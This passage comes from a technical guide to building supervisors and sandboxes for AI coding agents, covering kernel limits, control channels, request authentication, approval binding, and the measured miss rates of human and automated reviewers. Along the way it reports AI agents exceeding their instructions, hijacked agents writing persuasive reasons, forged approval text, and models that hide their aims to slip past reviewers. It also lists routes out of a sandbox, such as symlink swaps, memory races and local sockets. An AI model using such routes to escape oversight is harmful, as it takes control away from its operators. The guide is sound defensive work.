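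The operator also has to plan which access the agent might need, because kernel rules on a running process are permanent. If the supervisor uses Landlock to block the package registry's port, it can't later lift that rule from the agent's process to let it download a package. The supervisor itself, rather than a kernel rule, has to control any access that it might grant during the run. A permanent rule can block files that the agent should never read, such as the programmer's private keys.

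### Which decisions go to the kernel

Wang and Zheng built Sandlock to decide each operation at the earliest point where a sound decision is possible. If the supervisor can decide before the command starts, it gives the kernel a fixed rule. If the decision depends on a value that exists only during the run, the kernel holds the call while the supervisor decides. Sandlock refuses any operation that neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide reliably.

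The coding agent's permissions to read system libraries and write in the repository are known in advance. Sandlock turns them into Landlock rules, so the test suite can open thousands of files without waiting for the supervisor.

To let the agent connect to the registry, a fixed rule could allow TCP connections to the port used for secure web traffic, but the agent could then reach nearly every website. Allowing only the registry requires checking the destination address when the program tries to connect, so the kernel holds the call while the supervisor compares the address with its list.

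The agent's program still controls the memory holding that address. Programs often have several threads, which run at the same time and share memory. While one thread waits for an answer, another could replace the approved address with a different one. If the supervisor then told the kernel to continue, the kernel would read the memory again and connect to the new address. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Sandlock's supervisor avoids it by copying the address once, checking the copy and making the connection itself from that copy, so the kernel never rereads the original.

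Program arguments are harder to handle safely. An operator might want to inspect them before the agent starts a new program, but they too are in memory that another thread can change. Sandlock freezes every process and thread that could alter that memory, reads the arguments, and lets the call proceed. Some Linux systems forbid this freezing. On those systems Sandlock refuses the call, because the arguments could change after inspection and a different command could run. This is inconvenient for an operator who has asked for the inspection, since the agent then can't start any programs.

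Inspecting arguments has limited value as a defence. Wang and Zheng say that blocking a program by name can't contain hostile code, which could rename the program or do the same job another way. They use the arguments as a sign that the work has reached a new stage. When the test runner starts, for example, the supervisor can remove the network access that the installer needed.

Memory is an exception to Sandlock's rule. A memory cap is known before the run, but the supervisor enforces it by counting the memory that programs request. Wang and Zheng wanted the same count to determine how much memory the machine appears to have when programs check. They concede that the kernel's own address-space limit is simpler, and that cgroups, a Linux facility for limiting the resources a group of processes can use, are stronger against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine, so cgroups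 are the better choice for a builder worried about such programs.

Sending network calls through the supervisor adds little delay. In Wang and Zheng's test, the median round trip for a small message rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, while a call to a language model takes at least 100 milliseconds. The kernel enforces rules based only on TCP ports, so they add no delay. There is less evidence on security. Sandlock passed all ten of the paper's checks, including attempts to read a forbidden file and contact an unlisted host, but Wang and Zheng chose the checks and did not report a test against a determined attacker. But Sandlock has only about 7,000 lines of code, few enough for a reviewer to read.

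### What Codex and Claude Code allow by default

Codex applies its sandbox automatically in its default mode, while Claude Code users have to turn theirs on. The defaults below come from the two companies' documentation as of June 2026.

| | Codex, working in a project | Claude Code, with its sandbox on |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Almost anything the user can read | The whole computer, except certain denied folders |
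| Writing | The project folder and temporary folders, apart from some protected configuration files | The current folder and everything below it, apart from some protected configuration files |
| Network | Off | No sites allowed in advance; the user gets a prompt for each new one |

The two companies give similar reasons for the write rule. It lets the agent do its main job without asking about every edit, and it stops the agent from changing files that affect the rest of the machine. If a folder has no version control, the record of earlier versions that lets a programmer undo changes, Codex recommends read-only access at launch instead.

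Both defaults are permissive about which files the agent can read. OpenAI's argument about compilers is sound for system folders but much weaker for a folder of private keys. Anthropic states that its default leaves cloud credentials readable, along with the SSH keys that log a user in to other machines. Its simple remedy is a pair of settings that block the home folder except for the project inside it. Some tools will fail until the user allows access to the folders they need, but this is a better starting point for an agent that reads strangers' text. By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands also inherit any credentials stored in environment variables, though the user can set an option to remove those for Anthropic and the cloud providers.

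Broad read access makes the network limit more important. Anthropic argues that the network limit also depends on the file access limit, because an agent that can write anywhere can alter the system until it gains network access. A builder who relaxes one limit therefore has to check that the other still holds.

When the coding agent needs its package, Codex blocks the download until someone approves a command with network access. Claude Code's proxy can request approval for the registry alone, which fits a narrow grant better but means more prompts if an installer contacts many sites. OpenAI combines the two approaches for its own staff. *Running Codex safely* describes a central policy that allows expected sites, blocks known unwanted ones and requires approval for the rest. The policy also permits only the two sandboxed modes, so employees can't select full access.

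Codex's cloud version avoids many downloads during the agent's run by installing packages beforehand. A set-up phase installs them with the network on, using any secrets it needs. The system then removes the secrets and starts the agent, with the network off by default. This works well for packages the project already lists, but it doesn't help an agent that discovers a missing library halfway through.

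The sandboxes also cover different parts of each product. Codex's sandbox covers its built-in file operations and the commands it runs. Claude Code's covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Its built-in tools for reading and editing files go through permission rules instead, so the harness, not the kernel, enforces those limits. To put everything inside one perimeter, an operator can run the whole Claude Code process in Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

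OpenAI also encourages users to fit the limits to the task. For a code review, it suggests making the source files read-only while allowing access to online documentation. Default limits are a guess at what an average task needs, so a supervisor that knows the specific task can often start the agent with less access.

### When the sandbox cannot start

Every step in the sequence can fail. Bubblewrap may be missing, or the kernel may be too old. On Ubuntu 24.04, a default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs until an administrator adds an exception. If a step fails, the supervisor has to either refuse to run the agent or run it with less protection.

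According to Anthropic's June 2026 documentation, Claude Code fails open by default. If a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported, it shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true makes it refuse to start instead. Anthropic intends that setting for organisations that treat the sandbox as a security requirement, and its sample configuration for them adds a second setting that stops the model from retrying failed commands outside the sandbox. The settings cover different failures, so an operator who wants the perimeter always up needs both. GitLab's agent platform also continues with a warning unless an administrator configures it to treat a missing sandbox as a failure.

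Sandlock needs the sixth version of Landlock, introduced in Linux 6.12, and fails closed by refusing to run on older kernels. If it instead applied whichever limits the kernel supported, the operator would have a weaker policy than the one they wrote and might not know it. Many machines therefore can't run Sandlock. Ubuntu 24.04, for example, originally came with Linux 6.8, and Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a related system with a newer kernel.

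Codex warns at start-up if bubblewrap is missing or the bundled substitute can't create a namespace, but OpenAI does not specify on that page whether later commands then run unprotected. An operator should test this with a harmless command before assuming either answer.

Failing open can be reasonable when someone is at the keyboard, because a developer whose coding tool won't start may switch to one with no sandbox. In Claude Code, commands that can't run in the sandbox go back to the ordinary permission prompts, so a person still has a chance to stop them. But Anthropic's own figures showed that people approve most prompts, and the warning is easy to forget after many commands.

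There is little reason to fail open when nobody is watching the agents. Suppose a company runs agents overnight on 200 machines and bubblewrap is missing from 10 of them. If the agents fail open, those 10 run outside the perimeter, all 200 may finish their tasks, and the only sign of trouble could be a line in a log. If they fail closed, the company finds 10 unfinished jobs in the morning and installs bubblewrap. A supervisor for unattended agents should therefore refuse to start unless every required limit is in place, and the operator should make any exception deliberately, for a particular machine.

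Partial failures need the same treatment and are harder to notice. On Linux, Claude Code's seccomp filter is an optional package that blocks Unix sockets. Without it, the sandbox can still start and restrict files, but a program may be able to contact other services on the machine. Another setting weakens the sandbox so that it can run inside a container, and Anthropic advises using it only when the container already provides enough isolation. A check that the sandbox is running would pass in both cases. The supervisor should instead compare each limit in the policy with the limits in force, and keep the child process waiting until they match.

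## Building the channel for the agent's requests

The control channel is a deliberate opening in the perimeter. The supervisor runs outside the sandbox with its user's rights, and it has to read whatever the agent sends. A bug in the code that reads those messages could give the agent the supervisor's powers, and a supervisor that misidentifies the sender could give an agent someone else's permissions. The channel therefore needs as much scrutiny as the file and network limits.

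When the coding agent finds that a package is missing, the model generates a tool call to request it. The harness turns this call into a message to the supervisor. The supervisor checks who sent the message, applies the policy and replies through the harness.

Some designs do without a written request. OpenShell intercepts the agent's attempt to reach a blocked site and, according to NVIDIA, shows it to the operator for approval. This works with an unmodified agent, but a connection attempt includes no explanation. A written request can include one, and the agent can ask before anything fails, but somebody has to adapt the harness. For example, *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a macOS prototype called Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC). Moving an agent to ZTAC means replacing its tools with calls to the supervisor, which the paper calls a broker.

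### Three ways to connect

The simplest transport on one machine is a socket pair, two connected endpoints that the supervisor creates before it forks. The supervisor keeps one end and the child inherits the other. Neither end has a name, according to the Arch Linux manual page, so an unrelated process has no address to connect to. The supervisor can identify the sender by the connection, because whatever arrives came from the child or from a process that got the endpoint from the child. The harness should therefore set its end to close whenever it starts another program, or every process in the test suite could send requests.

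On a socket pair, asking the Linux kernel for the sender's process number returns the number of the process that created the pair. That process is the supervisor, so the number doesn't identify the sender. A test in the code of nono, a sandboxing library for Linux and macOS, also gets the creating process's number.

A named local socket has a path in the file system, and any process with permission to use that path can connect. nono uses one for requests to open a web page, because the helper programs may have lost the endpoint they inherited. It creates the socket with owner-only permissions, checks with the kernel which user is connecting, and rejects everyone but the supervisor's user. On a laptop, this keeps out other people's accounts, but the programmer's other programs can still connect, as can a second agent under the same account. ZTAC also uses a named socket, and Commey requires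 a signature on every request for this reason.

Programs in different virtual machines can communicate through a VM socket, whose address is a machine number and a port instead of a path. The supervisor can't rely on the guest's kernel to identify the sender, because the agent may control that kernel. In Airlock, the firmware checks the VM's hash before the supervisor connects, and the broker inside the VM presents a certificate when it does. The certificate's private key is inside that VM, so an agent that took over the VM could use it. The supervisor can therefore be sure which machine sent a message, but not which program.

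In Abdollahi and colleagues' design, the supervisor opens this connection, choosing the port and the time, and its VM accepts no connections from the agent's side. If the supervisor listened instead, any program in the agent's VM could send it input at any time, and the supervisor would have to tell the real broker from an impostor. The messages still need checking, since a compromised broker can forge them.

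A socket pair has the same advantage, since the supervisor never listens for new connections. It is the better default for one agent on one computer.

### Closing the other local sockets

Like Docker's service, some other programs on a developer's machine accept instructions through local sockets. One example is the session bus, which connects desktop programs. If the agent can reach one of these programs, it has a second control channel, and the program at the other end doesn't apply the operator's policy. The code editor Zed therefore stops its agent's sandboxed commands from opening Unix sockets. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, they could otherwise use the sockets to run commands outside the sandbox. On macOS, Zed also restricts commands to a list of system services, and the list excludes any that can launch other programs.

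A complete block also cuts off a named control socket. Seccomp can't exempt that socket by its path because its filter can't read paths. An inherited socket pair still works because it is already open when the filter takes effect. Seatbelt can allow a single named socket, and ZTAC's profile does so. ZTAC also stops the programs it runs for the agent from connecting to that socket, so a script in the repository can't send its own requests.

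### A separate channel for the operator

The operator also sends messages to the supervisor to approve a request, change the policy or pause the agent. If these arrived on the agent's channel, the supervisor would have to recognise them by their content, which the agent can forge. The operator therefore needs a separate channel that the agent cannot reach.

*Giving a Cloud Agent Hands on Your Machine*, an undated account by Brightwave, a company that builds research agents, describes an agent that runs in the cloud but works on files on a customer's computer, where a separate process acts as supervisor. The agent requests operations over one channel, and the supervisor checks each request against the current permissions. A second channel carries decisions that a person has already made, such as choosing a folder in the system's file dialog, and the supervisor acts on them without a permission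 check.

Security then depends on what can send messages on the human's channel. In Brightwave's product, a desktop app relays messages from both the human and the agent, and it must send a message as the human's only after a real click. A bug in the app could make the agent's operation pass as a person's consent, so by Anderson's standard the app is part of the trusted computing base, even though Brightwave calls it a "dumb relay" with no security logic. Brightwave reduces the risk for dangerous actions by having its server withhold them until it has recorded a matching approval. This account comes from Brightwave itself and reports no tests.

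OpenShell's operator answers requests in a separate terminal program, and ZTAC's reviewer uses a command-line tool that writes to a store the agent can't reach. By default, nono asks for approval with a prompt in the terminal. A builder who uses a terminal prompt should make sure the agent can't send keystrokes to that terminal or write to it, since the agent could print a fake prompt.

The supervisor should never treat text in the agent's output as a command. If the agent prints "the user has approved this download", nothing should happen. Typing "yes, download it" in the chat with the agent shouldn't count as approval either, because the message goes to the model, and the supervisor can't verify whether the model relayed it accurately or made it up. The programmer has to approve the download in the supervisor's own window. This is inconvenient, so the agent's reply should at least tell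 the programmer where to answer.

### One request, field by field

The request below has the fields that Commey describes, with invented values for the coding agent's package download.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | `7c1e90…` | Identifies the agent by its public key |
| Request identifier | `req-0004` | Ties the answer and the log entry to this request |
| Tool | `download_package` | Names the operation |
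| Parameters | registry `packages.example`, package `datetools`, version `2.4.1` | Name the object |
| Stated reason | "test_dates fails because datetools is not installed" | Informs the reviewer |
| Time | 14:32:07 UTC, with the date | Exposes old messages |
| One-time number | 128 random bits | Exposes copies |
| Approval identifier | Empty | Refers to an earlier approval, if there is one |
| Signature | 64 bytes | Shows that the key's holder wrote the other fields |

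In ZTAC, the agent would use a general web tool and supply the complete address. A dedicated package tool is safer because the supervisor composes the address, as in Lampson's masking.

### How ZTAC authenticates the request

Before ZTAC considers whether to allow an operation, its supervisor makes these checks:

1. It verifies the signature. Both sides first put the message into a standard form with its fields in sorted order, so that they compute the signature over the same bytes.
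2. It confirms that the operator has enrolled the agent's key. The sender's identifier comes from a hash of the public key, so an agent can't use another agent's identifier without the matching private key.
3. It compares the time with its own clock and rejects a request outside a window, 30 seconds by default. It tolerates a time up to one second in the future.
4. It rejects a one-time number or request identifier that it has already seen within the window.
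5. It checks that the operator has given this agent the tool it names.
6. It adds the one-time number and the request identifier to a replay log and waits until both are on the disk. Only then does the request pass.

Several of these steps guard against replay, which means sending a genuine message a second time. A copy of the package request would have a valid signature, but the supervisor would recognise its one-time number. Because of the time window, the supervisor needs to store these numbers for only about 30 seconds instead of forever.

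The log has to be on disk because a restart clears the supervisor's memory. ZTAC also refuses requests signed before the supervisor started, which is nearly enough without the log. But the log is still needed because, if an agent's clock ran slightly fast and the supervisor restarted quickly, an old request could appear newer than the restart.

Authentication accounts for most of the channel's delay. In Commey's measurements, a request that did no work took 4.0 milliseconds, of which authentication took 3.6, mainly for the write to disk. The full delay for the coding agent's 6 requests comes to 24 milliseconds in 40 minutes, so a builder who uses the channel only for exceptions can ignore it. But ZTAC also sends the agent's own file reads through the channel, and a single client managed about 200 small reads a second. Reading 5,000 files would take 25 seconds at that rate.

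A valid signature identifies the agent that sent a request but doesn't show that the request is trustworthy. The agent can read its own private key, and Commey assumes that an attacker controls everything inside the sandbox. When one agent has a socket pair to itself, the connection already identifies it, and a signature adds little. Signatures are worth adding when several agents share a named socket.

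ZTAC shows the stated reason to reviewers and logs it, but never uses it to authorise anything. Brightwave explains that no rule could rely on the reason, because a request looks the same whether the user or a hidden line in a document prompted it. Zed also makes its agent give a reason, and advises users to decide whether it makes sense before they approve. This check works when an honest agent has a bad plan, but if the agent has been hijacked, the attacker may have written the reason to persuade the reviewer. Commey says ZTAC's guarantees don't cover reviewers who are persuaded. An approval prompt should therefore put the operation first and label the reason as the agent's own words.

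### nono's request and decision types

nono's published format is simpler and deals mainly with files. Suppose the missing package is already in a cache folder on the programmer's machine, outside the repository. The agent could ask to read the folder and avoid the download altogether. Its request would have six fields:

- `request_id`: `req-0005`
- `path`: `/home/ana/.cache/packages/datetools`
- `access`: read (the other choices are write, and both)
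- `reason`: "Use the cached copy of datetools", which the agent may leave out
- `child_pid`: 4127, the number of the process making the request
- `session_id`: `sess-018`, which groups the requests of one run

The request format has no signature, timestamp or separate nonce, so the supervisor has to rely on the connection to identify the sender and on the request ID to detect duplicates. The sender fills in the process ID and session itself, so the supervisor should treat both as unverified.

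nono has three decisions: granted, denied with a reason, and timed out. Its kernel limits never loosen once they are in force, as nono's introduction makes clear, so after granting a request the supervisor opens the file itself and passes the open file to the child.

Timeouts are easy to mishandle because nono's code has one check for "granted" and another for "denied", and both return false on a timeout. A harness that goes ahead whenever the answer is not a denial therefore fails open when the operator doesn't respond in time. It should go ahead only on an explicit grant. nono's guidance is that supervisors should also treat an error in the approval program as a denial.

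A second message type lets the child ask the supervisor to open a web page in the user's browser, usually so that the user can log in to a service. The supervisor checks the address against a list of allowed sites and opens it outside the sandbox. The list restricts only the site, so the rest of the address can contain text that the agent chose. The operator should therefore list only sites to which the agent can safely send data.

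### What to tell the agent

A complete set of answers has four members, and each should tell the agent what it can do next.

| Answer | Meaning | What the agent should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | The supervisor allows the operation | The exact operation and object, and when the permission ends |
| Refused | The policy or the operator forbids it | Which limit applies, that repeating the request won't help, and what it can do instead |
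| Held | A person has to decide | An identifier for the request, and that it can carry on with other work |
| Expired | Nobody answered in time, or the agent didn't use an approval in time | That it has no permission, and whether it may ask again |

Refusals need the most careful wording. When an OpenShell operator refuses a connection, the agent gets a network error, according to NVIDIA's *Which Runtime Surfaces Blocked AI Agent Network Requests to an Operator* (2026). The agent may be unable to tell this from a broken connection, and may keep trying. codex-cli-sdk, a library for programs that control Codex, distinguishes a denial, after which the agent should try another approach, from an "abort", which stops the session until the user's next command. Telling an agent to find any alternative is risky, given Anthropic's warning about what agents do when a task is impossible. Naming the permitted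 alternatives is better. For example, the coding agent could be told that the registry is off limits for this run, and that it should finish what it can and report the missing package.

An attacker can learn something about the policy from a detailed refusal, but the perimeter shouldn't depend on keeping the policy secret. In Commey's threat model, the attacker already knows it. The supervisor can explain the rule that applied without listing all the others.

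When ZTAC holds a request for review, it immediately returns an identifier, and the agent resends the request once the reviewer has approved it. The resent request needs a new timestamp, one-time number and signature, or it will fail authentication. nono's supervisor instead waits while the approval program decides, which is simpler but can leave the agent idle.

Brightwave warns against keeping a held request only in memory or on an open connection, because its users close their laptops and come back three hours later, and its servers restart in the meantime. It stores each pending approval where it will survive a restart, with an expiry time measured in hours. ZTAC's approvals expire after ten minutes, which suits a programmer at the keyboard but would not work for an agent whose requests wait overnight.

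### Limits on size and rate

The supervisor has to protect itself from oversized and incomplete messages. Each nono message starts with four bytes that give its length, and nono rejects any message over 64 KiB before allocating memory for it. On its named socket, nono handles one request per connection and stops waiting for a read after five seconds, so a client that sends half a message can't stall the supervisor for long.

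A 64 KiB limit on each request protects memory but does little to keep secrets from leaking. The coding agent's 6 requests could carry 384 KiB, and a private key takes up only a few KiB. This is dangerous when requests leave the machine. For example, nono can send them to an outside system for approval, including whatever the agent wrote in the reason field. A builder should limit each field separately. With a 200-character limit on the reason, 6 requests could carry at most 1,200 characters of free text. A supervisor that forwards only the tool and its checked parameters sends no free text.

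Rate limits keep an agent from overwhelming the reviewer with prompts or crowding out other agents. Commey leaves attempts to overload ZTAC out of scope, so the builder has to add this protection. ZTAC's supervisor also handles one request at a time, so agents that share it can delay one another. Grith's *Rate limiting*, which documents a filter for agents' tool calls, describes separate counts for each session and type of operation, over a rolling minute and a five-second burst. An earlier version gives sample limits of 30 file writes, 20 shell commands and 60 network requests a minute.

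The coding agent averages about one control request every seven minutes, so a limit of five a minute would never affect it. A separate limit on held requests, perhaps three at a time, protects the reviewer's attention more directly. Beyond either limit, the supervisor should refuse the request, say when the agent may ask again, and alert the operator, since a sudden flood of requests may mean that the agent is stuck in a loop or that someone else is controlling it. If an agent can start new sessions, the limits should cover all its sessions together. Otherwise it could get around them by starting another session.

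## Deciding whether to grant a request

Authentication establishes which agent sent a request, but the supervisor still has to decide whether to grant it. Fixed rules can settle many requests, and a person or a second AI model has to judge the others. Whoever decides needs to know what the operation would act on, which the wording of a request often doesn't make clear.

### From request to answer

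The supervisor can put every request through the same four steps:

1. It resolves the request, which means turning the names in it into a specific object, such as one file on the disk or one port on one server. If it can't, it refuses.
2. It finds the rule in the policy that covers this operation on this object.
3. It follows that rule and allows the operation, holds it for a reviewer, or refuses it.
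4. When it carries out an allowed operation, it checks that it has reached the object it resolved in step 1.

Commey's ZTAC prototype works this way, and its default policy shows one way to sort operations. The agent can read most of the project, run tests and look at the repository's history without asking. ZTAC holds requests to commit changes, to read files that probably contain passwords, and to write files that other tools will run later, such as an editor's task settings. It refuses all direct writes to the folder where Git, the version-control program, keeps its records.

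ZTAC allows any path in the project that matches none of its 26 default rules. This is reasonable for a folder where the agent has to work. For requests that reach outside the perimeter, the opposite default is safer, so the supervisor should send an unmatched request to a person, or refuse it if nobody is available.

For the coding agent, the operator might allow packages that the project already lists, hold any other package from the same registry, and refuse all other registries. The project doesn't list `datetools`, so the supervisor holds the request.

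Rules can't settle every request, because they match commands, paths and addresses, while people often care about contents or meaning. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code with the controls built into the product. No permission rule matches an instruction such as "never commit secrets", because permission rules don't inspect the contents of a commit. Built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of the instructions according to an automated count, and human labelling suggested that this figure was too high. The rest need someone or something to exercise judgement.

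### The name and the object

Suppose the repository contains `current.cfg`, a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file. Today it points to `test.cfg`, so a program that opens `current.cfg` gets the contents of `test.cfg`. Next week, a release script points the link at `live.cfg`, which holds the passwords for the live service. A rule that protects `live.cfg` by name won't match a request to read `current.cfg`, although the request would then reveal those passwords.

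Commey calls this a name/object gap. People write policies in terms of names, and models produce names, but the operating system acts on objects. The same gap appears when a program's options change what it does, when settings inside a repository affect a command, and when another tool later runs a file that the agent wrote.

ZTAC follows any links first, then checks that the real path is inside the project and applies its policy rules to that path. Anthropic also recommends following links first, because a link inside a folder the user has shared can lead outside it.

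The link might change between the check and the read, so ZTAC records the file's inode number, which identifies the file on its disk whatever name a program uses for it. To read the file, ZTAC goes through the folders one at a time without following links, then compares the inode number of the file it reached with the recorded one. If they differ, the read fails.

Sometimes the supervisor can't resolve a name with confidence. A file can have several equal names, called hard links, and a rule might protect any of them. ZTAC holds a direct request to read such a file because it doesn't have the other names.

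Packages have the same problem. `datetools` version 2.4.1 is a name, and the file the registry sends is the object. If a trusted source publishes the file's hash, the supervisor can put the hash in the grant and reject a download that doesn't match.

### Binding an approval to the object

An approval can also be applied to the wrong object. The programmer might approve a request to read `current.cfg` while it links to the test settings, and the link might change before the agent uses the approval. If the approval records only the name, it would still appear valid.

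When ZTAC holds a request, it stores the agent's identity, the tool, the exact parameters and the resolved object. The programmer sees "read test.cfg" instead of the name in the request. When the agent resends an approved request, the supervisor resolves everything again and accepts the approval only if all four items still match. The agent can use the approval once, within the ten-minute limit.

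For a commit, the object includes the repository's state, so the approval lapses if the agent prepares different changes after the review. Commey concedes that this protection is incomplete for merges and other commands that rewrite history, because the binding omits some of the state they depend on.

This is easy to get wrong. ZTAC originally bound approvals only to the request's parameters, and Commey found the mistake while building the tests. It was one of eight flaws found during testing and code review. Seven of the eight were name/object gaps, which ZTAC was designed to close.

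Many products let a user approve more than one operation at a time. OpenAI's Codex, for example, lets users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. A session-wide approval means fewer prompts, but it covers objects nobody has looked at yet. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, warns that "always allow" choices silently widen what the user trusts. Builders who offer such choices should at least limit each one to a narrow operation and a known set of objects.

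### How ZTAC performed in its author's tests

Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks, assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent. After each attack, the test harness checked the files, network logs and repository history to see whether the attack had reached its goal. Commey also ran the attacks against simpler designs, including an allowlist (a fixed list of permitted tools and arguments) and another that added a sandbox around each command, modelled on the sandboxes in commercial agents.

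| Design | Attacks that succeeded, of 74 | Attacks held for review | Harmless operations completed, of 46 | Workflows completed, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Tool allowlist | 66 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC without the sandbox around the agent | 12 | 13 | 43 | 4 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

The two successful attacks sent secrets to a destination the policy allowed. ZTAC blocked 58 other attacks outright and held 14 more for a reviewer, who took no action during the tests. Those 14 count as contained only if a real reviewer would have refused them.

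Commey removed parts of the system one at a time and counted how many more attacks succeeded. Removing the rule that some requests need approval caused the largest increase, with 18 more attacks succeeding. Removing the sandbox around the agent let 10 more succeed, because the agent could then act without sending a request. Without the binding of approvals to objects, 2 more succeeded.

ZTAC's strictness caused the three workflow failures. Those workflows needed to start further processes, create a separate Python environment, or use a form of commit that ZTAC blocks by design. Build tools routinely start other processes, so many real projects could not use the prototype as it stands. Speed is less of a concern, since resolving an empty request and consulting the policy took only 12 microseconds of the 4.0-millisecond median.

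Commey built both the system and the attacks, so the result of 2 out of 74 is hard to generalise. The suite concentrates on gaps between names and objects, so a design made to close those gaps should do well on it and an allowlist should do badly. All the tests used one small Python project on a Mac, and Commey reports repeatedly finding new ways for a name and an object to differ while extending the suite. The results support binding decisions to objects, but an operator can't use them to estimate what share of real attacks ZTAC would stop.

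### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic calls the loss of attention among Claude Code's users "approval fatigue". Users approved 93% of prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. An outside research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

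The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated alternative that it sells. Even so, a reviewer would have to be several times better than the testers before an operator could rely on it. If ZTAC's reviewer did only as well as they did, about 12 of the 14 held attacks would go ahead.

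*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a set-up script looks routine whatever the script contains.

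Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but a plan describes something that a programmer can judge. A supervisor's prompt should do the same by naming the resolved object and the effect, such as "download `datetools` 2.4.1 from packages.example; this project has not used it before".

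Reducing prompts also helps, provided the right ones remain. Anthropic's sandbox cut prompts by 84%. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex documentation, recommends changing the sandbox's limits when too many ordinary actions need review, and keeping any exceptions narrow. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports that, in a payment-and-email test with simulated approvers, its designs completed all 97 harmless tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts per task.

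Users left to reduce prompts themselves tend to allow too much. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI found that a sizable minority of the company's own Codex users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, cautions against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, since they may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A supervisor therefore shouldn't infer new rules from a user's past approvals.

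### Automated reviewers

A second model can also judge the requests, as in Codex's Auto-review. The agent stays in its sandbox, and when it asks to cross the boundary, a separate agent approves or denies the request and gives its reasons. Under OpenAI's policy, the reviewer denies critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has clearly authorised them. If the reviewer crashes or runs out of time, the action does not run.

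*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user.

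In the team's published results, auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, so it wrongly stopped about 0.9%, assuming the users were right. On artificial test cases, it caught 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went beyond its instructions, and 99.3% of those caused by planted instructions. The 99.3% figure excludes destructive deletions and data tampering; including them lowers it to 90.2%, although the team considers many of the extra misses too minor to block.

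Claude Code's auto mode covers more than requests to leave a sandbox. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it lets through file reads and edits inside the project and sends most other actions, including shell commands, to a classifier, a model that labels each one "allow" or "block". The model first makes a fast check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step.

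The second check makes auto mode less annoying and somewhat less safe. It cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. But it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on a set of real overeager actions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The overeager set had only 52 actions, so the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

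The two companies disagree about what a reviewer should read. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but removes the agent's own explanations and the output of its tools so that neither those explanations nor a comment planted in the output can be used to persuade the classifier to approve a request. Codex's reviewer also reads the agent's visible messages and relevant tool output. These can show where a file name or a job number came from, but they give an attacker more ways to influence the reviewer. Anthropic's choice seems better for a supervisor that already resolves each object itself, because the supervisor can supply the missing facts from its own checks.

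In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack auto mode with artificial cases, and the miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026.

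besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary of an independent stress test, reports a much worse result. The testers wrote 128 deliberately vague requests for jobs such as cleaning up old branches, which led to 253 actions. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked. Some of these never reached the classifier, but among the actions it did examine, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Another model did most of the labelling, with human checks, and everyday requests are usually clearer than these. The result still shows how much a reviewer's accuracy depends on whether the user has said exactly what they want.

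A reviewer can judge only the actions that reach it. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes agents that did more than their users had asked while staying within their permissions. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, a limit on each payment left the total unlimited until the designers added a cap across payments. A supervisor should therefore also keep count of what it has granted over a session. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

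### What the error rates mean for 6,000 requests

Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000 tasks like the coding agent's and send 6 requests per task, or 6,000 in all. If 1% are harmful, there are 60 harmful requests and 5,940 harmless ones. An automated reviewer that misses 10% of the harmful requests lets 6 through. If it also wrongly holds 2% of the harmless ones, that adds about 119 unnecessary holds.

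The published error rates give very different results for the same 6,000 requests:

| Source of the error rates | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests held | Harmful requests that pass, of 60 | Harmless requests held, of 5,940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 10% | 2% | 6 | 119 |
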